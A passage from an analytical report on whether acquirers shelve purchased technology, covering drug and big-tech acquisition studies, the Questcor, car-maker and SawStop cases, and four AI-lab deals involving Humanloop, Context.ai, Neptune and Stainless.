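| The company was already failing and came cheap | Compare progress before the sale, and prices | There was no earlier decline and no discount |

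The tests for delay and for choosing among several projects are convincing, but the test for hiring is less so. A buyer may have bought a company hoping to keep its inventors even if most of them later left. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not link inventors to the particular drugs that buyers dropped.

Jason Albert, an economist at a consultancy, also objects in Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* that the study defines overlap differently from how competition authorities define a market. Two antidepressants may compete for the same patients even though they work by different mechanisms, while a pill and an injection with the same mechanism may not. The researchers' checks suggest that their definition may be too narrow. When they separated out projects that shared only a disease with the buyer's drugs, the smaller fall after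 other non-overlapping purchases was no longer statistically significant. Some purchases the study counted as non-overlapping may therefore have been killer acquisitions too.

Albert's more serious objection is that the study counts patent applications and trials as progress, when whether a drug reaches patients matters more. A company that already sells a similar drug may recognise and drop a hopeless project sooner, yet be just as likely to bring a good one to market. Looking at single-drug companies does not rule this out, because a buyer can judge one drug as well as it can judge several. A separate analysis found that overlapping projects were also less likely to advance to the next phase of clinical trials, but correct early decisions to stop would produce the same result.

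The pattern across markets is a better answer to Albert. If overlapping buyers simply knew more, they should also drop bad projects early in crowded markets, but development falls mainly where there is little competition. Albert accepts that the study provides "strong suggestive, but not definitive, evidence" of killer acquisitions. It remains unproved how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, and which buyers meant to shelve them. The study's opening example, Questcor's purchase of the US rights to a competing hormone drug, is one of the few cases where a regulator has alleged that motive.

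### How often software products close

Politicians have already used the drug results in debates about technology. A US House of Representatives report on digital markets cites the work, according to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights. But software has no equivalent of Pharmaprojects, so researchers usually have to judge a product's fate from its website and press coverage.

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, traced 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2017. By September 2019, the buyers had discontinued 105 of the products, or 60%, most of them within a year. Another 47 were still running, and the fate of 23 was unclear. Apple had discontinued 79% of its purchases and Microsoft 50%.

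"Discontinued" here means that the buyer no longer supplied, maintained or upgraded the product under its original brand name, so a product that survived under the buyer's name could count as discontinued. This may partly explain Apple's high rate, since Apple sells most of its products under a single brand.

As in the drug study, products were more likely to close if they overlapped with the buyer's business. The difference was about 20 percentage points for products in the buyer's core business, meaning its main source of income or, for Google and Facebook, the services that attract users. A buyer trying to remove competitors would produce this pattern, but so would one absorbing useful technology, because a company has little need for a second brand in a market it already serves. Gautier and Lamesch say they cannot tell from their data whether a product closed because it failed, because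 the buyer wanted its staff or technology, or because the buyer wanted to remove a competitor. They still conclude that authorities should examine such deals more closely.

Newer work distinguishes renamed products from those that have disappeared. In *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, Bottan and Gautier (2025) compared the AI companies that the same five buyers acquired from 2015 to 2021 with a broader sample from their earlier paper, *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*. For example, when Amazon bought Elemental Technologies and renamed it AWS Elemental, they classed the product as integrated, not discontinued.

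| What happened to the product | AI companies | All industries |
|---|---|---|
| Still available with its own brand and website | 7 (13%) | 61 (19%) |
| Available through the buyer's website | 3 (5%) | 38 (12%) |
| No longer available, without an announcement | 41 (73%) | 156 (48%) |
| Closed after an announcement | 5 (9%) | 43 (13%) |
| Unknown | 0 | 29 (9%) |
| Total | 56 | 327 |

The closure rate was 82% for AI companies and 61% overall. Part of that difference comes from products whose fate is unknown. Excluding them raises the overall rate to 67%. Bottan and Gautier suggest that buyers of AI companies may have cared more about the technology than the product, or that young AI companies may fail more often. They did not test either explanation.

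According to Gautier's *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products*, Affeldt and Kesler found in 2021 that about half of the Google Play apps the five companies acquired were discontinued, and that the rest stayed available but began to collect more data about their users.

Other studies describe which companies the technology giants buy, but not how many products they close. According to Gautier and Maitry (2024), Argentesi and co-authors sorted the purchases of Amazon, Facebook and Google from 2008 to 2018 into nine groups by what the products did. All three had bought many data-analytics companies. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 study covers acquisitions from 2010 to 2019 that the five largest technology companies did not have to report for merger review. It shows that many purchases escape scrutiny, but it does not track what happened to the acquired products.

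Counts of acquisitions also exclude other forms of influence. Blankertz and colleagues identify more than 6,000 companies that Google has bought, invested in or otherwise supported. Google bought only a small fraction of these outright. Bottan and Gautier find that acquisitions by the five companies fell from 153 in 2015–2017 to 47 between 2022 and July 2025, while the share involving AI rose from 18% to 29%. Their figures leave out purchases by subsidiaries, and lists of acquisitions would not normally include licence-and-hire deals. The fall may therefore partly reflect a change in how large companies obtain technology.

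### Whether the technology survives

A product's disappearance would matter less if other people went on using its technology. In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) looked for signs of this in patent records. They studied 1,190 start-up acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and Qualcomm.

Patent applications cite earlier patents on related technology. After an acquisition, the start-up's patents received about 1.1 more citations a year than comparable patents, which averaged 0.8. Without the buyer's own citations, the increase was 0.85. The increase was 0.43 when the researchers combined patents on the same invention.

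They also measured new patenting in each field after an acquisition. Patenting generally rose in fields where the large companies made several purchases. The effect of a first purchase is unclear because the paper's text reports a rise of about 13%, but the table it cites shows a small, statistically insignificant fall. Buyers also tended to choose fields that were already growing, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing each field with another that had grown at a similar rate.

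On average, about 45% of the start-ups' employees were still with the buyer three years later. Citations rose less where more employees stayed. Ederer and colleagues suggest that people who leave take their knowledge to other companies. If so, a buyer that closes a product may not suppress the ideas behind it.

This is good evidence against the idea that large technology companies routinely buy start-ups to stop progress in a field. It is less useful for detecting shelving, because other inventors can cite a patent even if its owner has shelved the invention. The buyer's own citations are more reassuring, because they suggest that its engineers were building on the technology. But only about a third of the start-ups held any patents, so there is no citation evidence about the rest. The researchers do not rule out killer acquisitions in individual cases.

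Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas (2023), in *Killer Acquisitions: Evidence from EC Merger Cases in Digital Industries*, examined mergers that the European Commission had reviewed. They found no sign that the acquired products had disappeared, that competitors had grown weaker, or that innovation or the entry of new companies had slowed. They also pointed out that closing a product does not necessarily weaken competition, since customers may have plenty of alternatives.

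Ivaldi and co-authors studied only a few cases, and shelving is unlikely to show up among reviewed mergers. The Commission's review thresholds depend largely on the companies' sales, so most purchases of young start-ups fall below them. A buyer that wanted to shelve a rival's technology would have good reason to buy the rival early, before its sales were large enough to trigger a review.

### Why a closed product is weaker evidence than a halted trial

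A drug project is easy to identify because it concerns a particular molecule, with patents tied to it. The owner must run expensive, regulated trials before selling the drug. If those trials stop and nobody else holds the rights, patients will almost certainly never get it. Researchers can see that the trials have stopped without the owner's help, and they can compare the project with similar ones that no company acquired.

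A buyer of a software product, by contrast, can close it and keep using its code. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their approach is harder to apply to technology companies because patent protection is weaker, keeping skilled staff is important and data are scarce.

The software studies also lack a good comparison with start-ups that stayed independent, so they cannot show how many of the closures the acquisitions caused. Many young companies fail, and a 60% closure rate after acquisition would be unremarkable if half of similar products closed anyway.

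Closure counts can also miss shelving. A buyer might keep selling an old version of a tool while abandoning a much better one that the acquired staff had nearly finished. The product would count as continued, even though the buyer had shelved the most valuable technology.

### Can either rate be applied to AI safety companies?

The drug study's 5.3% is the share of acquisitions that involved overlap multiplied by the estimated share of those that were killer acquisitions. Neither share is known for AI safety companies. Suppose 23.4% of overlapping safety acquisitions were killer acquisitions, as estimated for drugs. Killer acquisitions would then make up about 12% of all safety acquisitions if half involved overlap, and about 2% if only a tenth did.

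There is little reason to expect buyers to end acquired AI safety projects at the same rate as acquired drug projects. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that a new drug costs between $800 million and $1 billion to develop. Finishing a monitoring tool or a set of model tests usually costs far less, so a buyer saves less by stopping. Keeping such a tool secret is also harder than withholding a patented molecule.

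The drug study's method is also a poor fit for safety tools, because it treats purchases without overlap as ordinary and compares other purchases against them. A safety tool seldom competes with a frontier lab's own products, so its purchase would count as ordinary even if the lab shelved it to avoid its costs or its findings.

The 82% closure rate comes from a more similar industry, but the 56 companies it covers worked on AI of every kind. All of them were acquired before the end of 2021, none by OpenAI or Anthropic. The rate also measures product closure, which is much broader than shelving.

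The rate at which acquired products are closed helps in judging an accusation of shelving. Suppose every purchase made to shelve a technology ends in a closed product, and 82% of other AI purchases do too. Someone who put the chance of shelving at 5% before the product closed should raise it only to about 6% afterwards. The closure of a safety product after a sale is therefore very weak evidence of suppression by itself.

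Better statistics would require tracking each tool's development before and after it was bought, and comparing it with similar tools that nobody bought. Public code repositories could provide this data for open-source tools, because they show when programmers last changed the code. For private tools, only the buyer's records would show whether anyone still used them.

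## Court and regulatory records from other industries

Regulators and plaintiffs can sometimes force a company to hand over its internal records. Three American cases show how much such records can prove. In the first, a drug company bought the US rights to a competing drug. In the second, car makers allegedly agreed to hold back pollution controls, and in the third, table saw makers allegedly agreed to refuse a device that prevents injuries. No court found that anyone had suppressed a technology in these cases, although two ended in settlements that restricted what the companies could do.

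### Questcor and Synacthen

Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of pigs. It is typically the first drug doctors try for infantile spasms, a rare and serious seizure disorder in babies. For other conditions, including the kidney disorder nephrotic syndrome, they use it only after other treatments have failed. Questcor bought the drug in 2001 for $100,000 plus royalties. A vial cost $40 then, and by 2017 it cost more than $34,000. These figures come from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed with five states. Acthar had no patent, but it was the only drug of its kind available to treat patients in the United States.

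Synacthen Depot is a synthetic version of the same hormone. The Swiss company Novartis sold it abroad for many of the same conditions but never sought US approval. In late 2011 Novartis decided to sell the US rights.

The FTC alleged that Questcor had seen Synacthen as a threat since 2006, and by 2013 feared that it could "decimate" the business if another company won approval for it. Questcor's senior officials had doubted that Synacthen had any positive value to them. But when they learned in October 2012 that someone else was trying to buy it, they contacted Novartis immediately. Three other companies planned to develop the drug and sell it well below Acthar's price.

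Questcor won by guaranteeing Novartis at least $135 million. Retrophin, a losing bidder, had offered $16 million, according to the law firm McDermott. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the FTC describes the losing offers as including royalties and payments on approval. Still, as the pre-emption model predicts, a company protecting a monopoly can afford to outbid a newcomer. Annual sales of Acthar, the drug Questcor was protecting, passed $1 billion in 2015. Retrophin sued Questcor in 2014 and later settled. It alleged that Questcor had also agreed to pay Novartis in full even if the authorities made Questcor give up the rights.

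Mallinckrodt, another drug company, bought Questcor in August 2014 and settled with the FTC in January 2017. Under the terms in the FTC's *Joint Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2017), Mallinckrodt paid $100 million and had to license Synacthen to an approved company for infantile spasms and nephrotic syndrome. It also had to notify the FTC before buying any similar drug, and it could not talk to doctors or hospitals about the licensee's trials for those two conditions. Mallinckrodt denied breaking the law, and the settlement does not count as evidence that it did.

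The internal documents became public through a different case. After Mallinckrodt filed for bankruptcy in 2020, Humana and other health insurers claimed they were owed $382 million for overpriced Acthar, according to ABI's *Mallinckrodt Drug Insurers Denied Chapter 11 Price-Gouging Claims*. Judge John Dorsey of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware held a two-week trial and gave his findings in *In re Mallinckrodt PLC* (December 2021).

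In a November 2013 presentation for Mallinckrodt, quoted in the opinion, the bank Barclays called Questcor's purchase of Synacthen "a defensive move to acquire a potential future competitor". Mallinckrodt's staff wrote that Questcor had "walled off possible weaknesses". These are the most direct statements of motive in the opinion, but neither came from Questcor. Barclays was writing for a client that wanted to know how safe Acthar's profits were.

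The evidence about Mallinckrodt's own motives is more direct. In February 2016 its chief strategy officer assumed that Synacthen would take more than half of Acthar's patients with infantile spasms, and calculated that a two-year difference in the launch date could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Other employees worried in emails about launching Synacthen for any disease at all.

Mallinckrodt nevertheless spent years developing Synacthen. The contract with Novartis contained an efforts clause, which obliged the buyer to work at developing or selling the drug. Mallinckrodt found a new manufacturer because the existing one could not have passed an inspection by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It chose to test Synacthen on Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease for which Acthar was not an established treatment. It put the chance of success at about 15% and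 expected to charge roughly $300,000 a year. Then the FDA approved a cheaper drug for the disease, and Mallinckrodt struggled to recruit patients and gave up in December 2019.

Mallinckrodt argued in its defence that the FDA's requirements, rather than the purchase, had kept Synacthen out of the United States. In American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*, the company points out that no earlier owner had tried to develop the drug there. A trial for infantile spasms would also have meant asking parents to give up an effective treatment for an experimental one.

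Competitors could also make their own version, since no patent covered Synacthen. Two days after losing the auction, Retrophin's chief executive called the loss a blessing in disguise because the active ingredient was easy to get. But when Retrophin sued, it argued that making a version from scratch would be slower and riskier. Retrophin had produced test batches by December 2014 but abandoned the project at the clinical-trial stage.

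The FTC's remedy also allowed a partial test of Mallinckrodt's defence. West Therapeutic Development received the Synacthen rights and data in 2017. It sought approval for the drug only as a diagnostic test, which avoided large trials. The FDA rejected the application in October 2019, as Medthority's *Complete Response Letter for injectable formulation of long-acting cosyntropin* (2019) reports, and West then gave up. Its failure supports Mallinckrodt's account, but not conclusively, because West got the data four years late and never ran the trials the 2013 bidders had planned.

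Judge Dorsey ruled against the insurers because they had not proved that a competing drug would have reached the market if Questcor had stayed out of the auction. He did not decide whether the purchase itself was illegal. The insurers appealed, and Ambro (2022), in *In re Mallinckrodt plc*, explains why they had a harder case to prove than the FTC. A private claimant seeking damages must show that the competitor would more likely than not have succeeded. In a government case, it can be enough to show that the competitor was a real threat at the time and that removing it could significantly help to preserve a monopoly.

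Acthar eventually got a competitor that the Synacthen purchase did not cover. ANI Pharmaceuticals revived an old natural version of the hormone and won FDA approval in November 2021. ANI Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported sales of $75.1 million for the drug in the first quarter of 2026.

The evidence for shelving does not establish all four things an accuser must show. Synacthen worked abroad, and Questcor had good reason to fear it. Questcor and then Mallinckrodt also kept the US rights from companies that wanted to compete with Acthar for more than three years. But Questcor and Mallinckrodt did work on the drug, and the FDA's demands are a serious alternative explanation for its failure. The documents are convincing evidence that the purchase protected Acthar, but much weaker evidence that Americans would otherwise have had a cheaper drug.

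### The car makers and pollution controls

By the 1950s, car exhaust was a major cause of the smog over Los Angeles. Engineers had two main ways to reduce the pollution. They could feed escaping gases back into the engine or clean the exhaust before it left the car. Either method made a car more expensive, and most of the benefit went to people other than its buyer.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953, Time reported, and named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators without suing them. The alleged agreement covered research, manufacture and installation. According to the court's ruling on the settlement, published by vLex, it also covered the purchase of patents from outsiders. If the car makers had agreed not to bid against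 one another, an inventor with a good device had nobody else to sell it to.

An important part of the alleged scheme was a cross-licence, signed in 1955, that let the companies use one another's patents. A cross-licence can spread a useful device quickly, but it removes much of the reward for inventing one, because competitors can copy it at once. And if no company moves first, regulators have no working example to cite when they press the companies to do better. The labs in the earlier example, which save money by buying a safety tool together, would have a similar motive.

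Among the government's most concrete allegations was that in 1964 the car makers agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which allowed it to require controls a year earlier. The car makers then found that they could equip their 1966 models. This sequence suggests that they could have moved faster than they admitted, but each company might have given the same cautious date without any agreement.

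The companies could also answer that federal officials had encouraged joint work on pollution controls, as Time noted. Engineers who share results may well make faster progress, so the existence of a joint programme did not show whether its members were speeding up or slowing down the work.

No court decided the question. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides published a proposed consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order, and it took effect in October 1969. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, but it did not require them to develop anything.

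States, cities and private claimants also sued, but they largely dropped the issue of delay in the consolidated cases. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a 1973 ruling, records that they relied mainly on the cross-licence and conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, or any conspiracy to stop outside manufacturers from developing devices. The "smog conspiracy" litigation therefore produced no judicial finding on whether cleaner cars would otherwise have arrived sooner, or by how much.

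### SawStop and the table-saw manufacturers

SawStop's safety device detects when a person touches a spinning saw blade and pulls the blade out of the way, as the law firm Patterson Belknap (2015) describes it. One of its inventors, Stephen Gass, began contacting saw manufacturers in 1999. According to Hilton's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.), Inc* (2016), SawStop showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and then held talks with Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi. None of the talks produced a lasting licence.

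SawStop sued in 2014, claiming that the manufacturers had agreed to boycott the device and had manipulated the industry's safety standards to keep it off the market. According to the suit, they feared that if one company sold a saw with the device, people injured on other companies' saws could cite it in lawsuits as a safer design. SawStop alleged that the manufacturers had discussed this at a trade association meeting in October 2001 and agreed on a common position.

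A manufacturer might also have refused SawStop's technology for ordinary reasons, such as the royalty or the cost of redesigning its saws. The manufacturers' trade association, the Power Tool Institute, openly opposed making the technology compulsory (Weissman, 2016, *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost*). American competition law allows companies to turn down a product independently and to lobby against a law that would require it. SawStop therefore had to show that the manufacturers had agreed to refuse, and several refusals at about the same time do not prove an agreement.

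The trial judge dismissed the case at the outset. In 2015 a divided appeals court revived the boycott claim but not the claim about safety standards, according to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). At that stage the judges had to take the facts from SawStop's complaint, as the South Carolina Law Review's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015) explains, so they decided only that the boycott claim was plausible enough to investigate.

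The investigation did not lead to a trial. In 2016 Judge Hilton ruled for the manufacturers because SawStop had sued too late, and the appeals court agreed in 2018. According to the appeal opinion published by case.law, SawStop knew of its claim by 2003 at the latest, so the four-year limit had expired by 2007. SawStop argued that the manufacturers had concealed the conspiracy. The judges rejected this and added that even if SawStop had only suspected a conspiracy, it should have investigated more diligently, according to Justia's summary of *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2018). The defence lawyers Reinhart put the claim at $200 million before any tripling of damages. The case ended with no remedy for SawStop and no ruling on whether the boycott had happened.

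The refusal did not bury the technology either. SawStop still owned its patents, and it went into business making saws of its own.

### What each case proved

| Case | Accusation | What the courts decided | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questcor | It bought a competing drug to protect a monopoly | Insurers did not prove that a competitor would have reached the market; the legality of the purchase remained undecided | $100 million and a licence to another company, by settlement |
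| Car makers | They agreed to hold back pollution controls | Nothing about whether they had delayed the technology | A ban on some forms of cooperation, by settlement |
| Table-saw makers | They agreed to refuse a safety device | SawStop sued too late | None |

Questcor left by far the best evidence of motive, partly because the drugs competed directly. A company that expects to lose customers to a new product will usually estimate how many, and those estimates stay in its files. Fear of regulation or lawsuits is harder to document. Employees have good reason not to write down that they are avoiding a safety device because it might make their other products look dangerous.

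Questcor is the closest match in form to the suspicion about AI, because a single company bought something that threatened it. It is a reasonable comparison for a hyperscaler that sells its own guardrails and buys a better one. For most other safety tools, the car and saw cases are better comparisons. A monitor or a test for dangerous behaviour resembles an exhaust control or a blade brake, because it adds to the cost of the main product and makes companies without it look bad. SawStop is especially close, because an outside inventor offered the device to companies that would have had to redesign their products around it.

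But neither the car makers nor the saw manufacturers needed to buy anything. If a lab dislikes a monitoring tool, the cheapest response is to decline to use it, as the saw manufacturers declined SawStop's licence. Safety technology could therefore go unused across the industry without any suspicious acquisitions. Buying the company makes sense as suppression only if the tool could hurt the lab without its cooperation. For example, an outside tester might publish damaging results, or a regulator might see a working product and make such tools compulsory.

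The comparison with carmakers is weaker when it comes to customers. Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner air for everyone else, whereas businesses that use AI agents want protection for themselves. Table-saw owners wanted protection too, which helps explain how SawStop could sell directly to them. Guardrail makers can also sell directly to customers, because a filter works from outside the model. An interpretability company has less freedom because its methods need access to a model's internal workings, which closed labs control, and building a competing frontier model would cost far more than building a saw. It can still work on models whose weights are public, but those are usually some months behind the best.

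Unlike Mallinckrodt, an AI company accused of shelving a software tool could not blame a regulator for keeping it off the market, because such tools generally need no equivalent of FDA approval. A claimant seeking damages would still have to show that the tool would have worked and that someone would have used it. If the tool had paying customers before the sale, that might be easier than proving that an untested drug would have passed its trials. Proving this could be just as hard for a research method that no lab had adopted.

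## AI evaluation and developer tools closed after a lab's deal

The evidence about AI labs' purchases comes mostly from company announcements, shutdown notices and the press, because the labs have not had to explain their purchases in court as Mallinckrodt did. Four deals since April 2025 look most like shelving. In each, a start-up told customers it would shut down its product, and its founders joined OpenAI or Anthropic.

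Of the four start-ups, only Humanloop and Context.ai were safety companies, and only in a broad sense. Both sold tools for testing or monitoring AI applications, but their customers mainly wanted to know whether a product built on a model worked well, not whether the model was dangerous. The other two made developer tools. Neptune's tracked the training of models, and Stainless's generated code libraries.

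### Humanloop and Anthropic

Humanloop started in 2020 as a spin-out from University College London. Companies used its platform to manage their language model prompts, score the answers and monitor their applications in use. Y Combinator, one of Humanloop's investors, lists 14 staff and names Gusto, Vanta and Duolingo as customers in its profile, *Humanloop*. The company had raised $7.91 million, according to *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025).

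On 17 July 2025, Humanloop emailed customers that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and had decided, as part of that process, to close its platform. A recipient posted the email on the forum Hacker News the same day (BillinghamJ, 2025, *Tell HN*). Humanloop stopped billing on 30 July but did not announce that it was joining Anthropic until 13 August. The platform closed to all customers on 8 September. They had 53 days from the first email to export their data before Humanloop deleted it. Humanloop told them it had tried to give as much notice as possible "whilst working through legal constraints", but did not specify the constraints.

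The two companies describe the deal differently. Humanloop (2025) wrote in its shutdown notice that it was closing "following our acquisition". City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reports that Anthropic confirmed it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. Anthropic had hired the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers. Humanloop may have been using "acquisition" loosely, or the talks may have begun with a purchase in mind and ended in a smaller deal. Neither side has published the terms.

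Anthropic's stated reason for the deal was the Humanloop team's skill. Brad Adams, who led product work on Anthropic's programming interface, said the team's experience in "AI tooling and evaluation" would help with safety work and building useful systems, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy*.

If Anthropic's account is right, it never owned Humanloop's software and so could not have shelved it. The code presumably stayed with a company that had just lost its founders and most of its engineers. BusinessCloud quotes a LinkedIn post in which one technology executive complained that investors in such start-ups "now own an empty shell". BusinessCloud found no evidence that Humanloop's investors were unhappy, and a partner at one of them publicly congratulated the founders.

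That shell does not appear to have produced a successor to the platform. Humanloop's software may therefore be neither in use nor on sale, the same result as shelving, even though the lab had no rights to the software that it could withhold. A lab that wanted to get rid of a small company's product could do so by hiring the people who keep it running.

It is hard to see why Anthropic would have wanted to shelve Humanloop's technology. Humanloop let its customers compare models from different developers, which would make it easier to switch to Anthropic's model, Claude, as well as away from it. Plenty of other tools offered the same comparison.

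### Context.ai and OpenAI

Two former Google employees, Henry Scott-Green and Alex Gamble, founded Context.ai in 2023 and raised $3.5 million. They sold a service for analysing conversation transcripts and a dashboard that showed customers how their models were performing, according to Mezha's *OpenAI brings in Context.ai startup team to improve evaluation of its AI models*. In April 2025 Context.ai announced that both founders were joining OpenAI and that it would wind down its products. Maginative reports that Scott-Green joined as a product manager "building evals" (evaluations).

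The companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI acquired the code or only hired the founders. There is also no public record of how many customers lost access. A two-year-old company with $3.5 million in funding would probably struggle to maintain its product after both founders left, regardless of what OpenAI thought of it.

In June 2026, OpenAI told users that it was winding down Evals, its own service for testing AI applications, and recommended the open-source tool Promptfoo instead (OpenAI, 2026). It is not public whether the Context.ai founders worked on Evals. But OpenAI's decision to retire its own testing service in favour of a more flexible one suggests that a lab can have ordinary reasons for closing such products.

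### Neptune and OpenAI

Training a large model constantly produces measurements, such as the size of the model's errors and how quickly they are shrinking. Neptune, a Polish company that began work in 2017, recorded these measurements and displayed them as charts. Researchers could compare thousands of training runs, inspect individual layers of a model and notice when something was going wrong. This may occasionally help with safety, but Neptune sold the product as a way to build better models faster.

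OpenAI had used Neptune for more than a year before it agreed to buy the company on 3 December 2025. It paid in stock, and The Information put the price at less than $400 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that it planned to integrate the tools "deep into our training stack". In *We are joining OpenAI*, Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), wrote that the team would keep building tools on top of Neptune for OpenAI's researchers and would wind down its services to everyone else.

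Neptune stopped new sign-ups at once. Customers whose data was on Neptune's servers had three months to move, and the service went offline on 6 March 2026, a day later than planned. Neptune then permanently deleted any remaining data, according to its *Service shutdown overview*. Customers who ran the software on their own machines negotiated individual arrangements, but Neptune (2025) warned them to download their copies before 8 March, when it would delete the files from its public store. It also promised refunds for unused time and said it would not pass customers' content or personal data to OpenAI.

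Neptune is the clearest case of a lab keeping a tool and ending everyone else's access to it. The technology worked well enough for OpenAI to rely on it, and OpenAI announced in advance that it would keep using it. Shelving is therefore very unlikely, although the evidence for continued use is OpenAI's plan and past practice rather than an outside check.

The deal shuts other model developers out, but OpenAI may have had a more ordinary motive. Selling to outsiders would have taken up the time of engineers whom OpenAI wanted for its own work. Other developers might have left anyway, as Scale AI's customers did after its deal with Meta.

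### Stainless and Anthropic

Programs reach an AI model through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. Most programmers do this with a ready-made code library called a software development kit (SDK). An AI company needs a library for each popular programming language and has to update all of them whenever the API changes. Stainless, which Alex Rattray founded in 2022, automated this work by generating libraries in TypeScript, Python, Go, Java, Kotlin and other languages from a single description of an API. It also made connectors that let AI agents use outside services.

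Anthropic announced its purchase of Stainless on 18 May 2026, reportedly for more than $300 million. The same day, Rattray (2026) told customers in *Stainless is joining Anthropic* that Stainless would wind down all its hosted products and accept no new customers, projects or libraries. Existing customers kept full ownership of the libraries they had already generated but lost the service that updated them.

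In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the team would improve Claude's ability to connect to data and tools. The announcement does not mention the wind-down, which Anthropic confirmed to the press, or that some of the "hundreds of companies" using Stainless were Anthropic's competitors. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google* lists OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Runway and Replicate as users, and other reports add Meta.

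Both companies documented OpenAI's use of Stainless. Stainless' customer story *OpenAI makes artificial intelligence accessible to millions* says that OpenAI had built its own Python library, which took more engineers than it could spare, and had used a free generator for another language, which drew complaints. An earlier version of OpenAI's page for its Python library also credited Stainless. The claims about Google and Meta seem to rest on press reports.

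Some commentators saw the purchase as an attack. *Anthropic Weaponizes AI Infrastructure With $300 Million Acquisition of Startup Stainless* describes it as cutting off a vital technical dependency for Anthropic's "fiercest rivals". This view has some merit, since Anthropic had worked with Stainless since the early days of its own API and almost certainly knew who Stainless's other big customers were.

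But the damage to OpenAI looks small. It has kept its Python library up to date, releasing a new version on 28 October 2026, according to the package listing (OpenAI, 2026). On the library's current page, OpenAI still describes it as generated from a description of the API, but no longer credits Stainless and does not name a replacement.

It is less clear when smaller customers lost the service. APIMatic's *For Stainless customers* gives 1 September 2026 as the end date for the hosted platform. Scalar's *The Stainless SDK generator wind-down* (2026) found no published end date for existing projects as of its last check on 26 September. Both companies sell generators that compete with Stainless's. APIMatic may have found the date in the transition guide Stainless gave its customers, which only account holders can open.

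### Which explanation fits best

None of the four deals passes the four-part test for shelving.

| Start-up | Did it work? | Did the lab have reason to fear it? | Did the lab leave it unused and unavailable? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | Yes, it had well-known customers | Slight: it helped customers compare models | Anthropic says it never owned it | Hiring |
| Context.ai | Probably, but there is little evidence | None known | Unknown | Hiring |
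| Neptune | Yes, OpenAI relied on it | None known | No, OpenAI planned to keep using it | OpenAI wanted the tool and team for itself |
| Stainless | Yes, Anthropic and OpenAI both used it | None known, but rivals relied on it | Unlikely, since Anthropic's own libraries depended on it | Anthropic wanted the team and tool, with foreclosure as a possible extra motive |

Shelving is hardest to rule out for Context.ai, because so little is known about what happened to its code. It is still a weak candidate, because nobody has suggested that its dashboard threatened OpenAI, and OpenAI put Context.ai's founders to work on the same problem.

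Hiring explains the Humanloop and Context.ai deals well, but a lab may hire engineers because it wants their skills or because it wants to keep them from a rival, as in the talent-hoarding model of Benkert and colleagues. In both cases the start-up's product closes and its staff get new jobs, so outsiders can't tell the motives apart without knowing who else was bidding.

Commercial weakness may also have played a part. Humanloop had only 14 employees after five years, and founders who are losing ground to competitors have more reason to take a job at a lab. But when the closure became public, a founder of Agenta, a competitor, called Humanloop's product one of the best in its field. Humanloop attributed the closure to the acquisition process in its email, though a company with poor sales would be unlikely to tell its customers so. The question can't be settled without revenue figures. Weakness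 is a much less convincing explanation for Neptune and Stainless, whose buyers reportedly paid hundreds of millions of dollars.

The two plausible explanations for the closure of Neptune and Stainless are deliberate foreclosure, meaning that a lab wanted to deny the service to rivals, and a lab's lack of interest in running a side business. Closing the service to everyone is consistent with both. The case for foreclosure would be much stronger if Anthropic had cut off only OpenAI and Google from Stainless and kept serving hundreds of other companies. Instead, Anthropic gave up income from customers who posed no threat to it, which suggests that it cared more about the engineers' time or thought the income too small to matter.

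Some recent purchases by companies other than labs make the second explanation more plausible. Postman, which sells tools for working with APIs, bought Fern, one of Stainless's competitors, in January 2026. Fern says its product and brand continue independently. Another competitor, liblab, joined Postman in November 2025 and told customers they could carry on as before. In August 2026 the software-monitoring company Dynatrace agreed to buy Arize, which sells monitoring and evaluation tools for AI. Arize's products were still running after the announcement, according to Langfuse. Postman and Dynatrace mainly sell tools to developers, so they have good reason to keep an acquired tool on sale. A lab earns its money from models and may see a small subscription service as a distraction. That could explain why labs close products that other buyers keep, without any wish to suppress technology,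 though three examples can't establish a pattern and early promises to customers don't always last.

### What former customers could use instead

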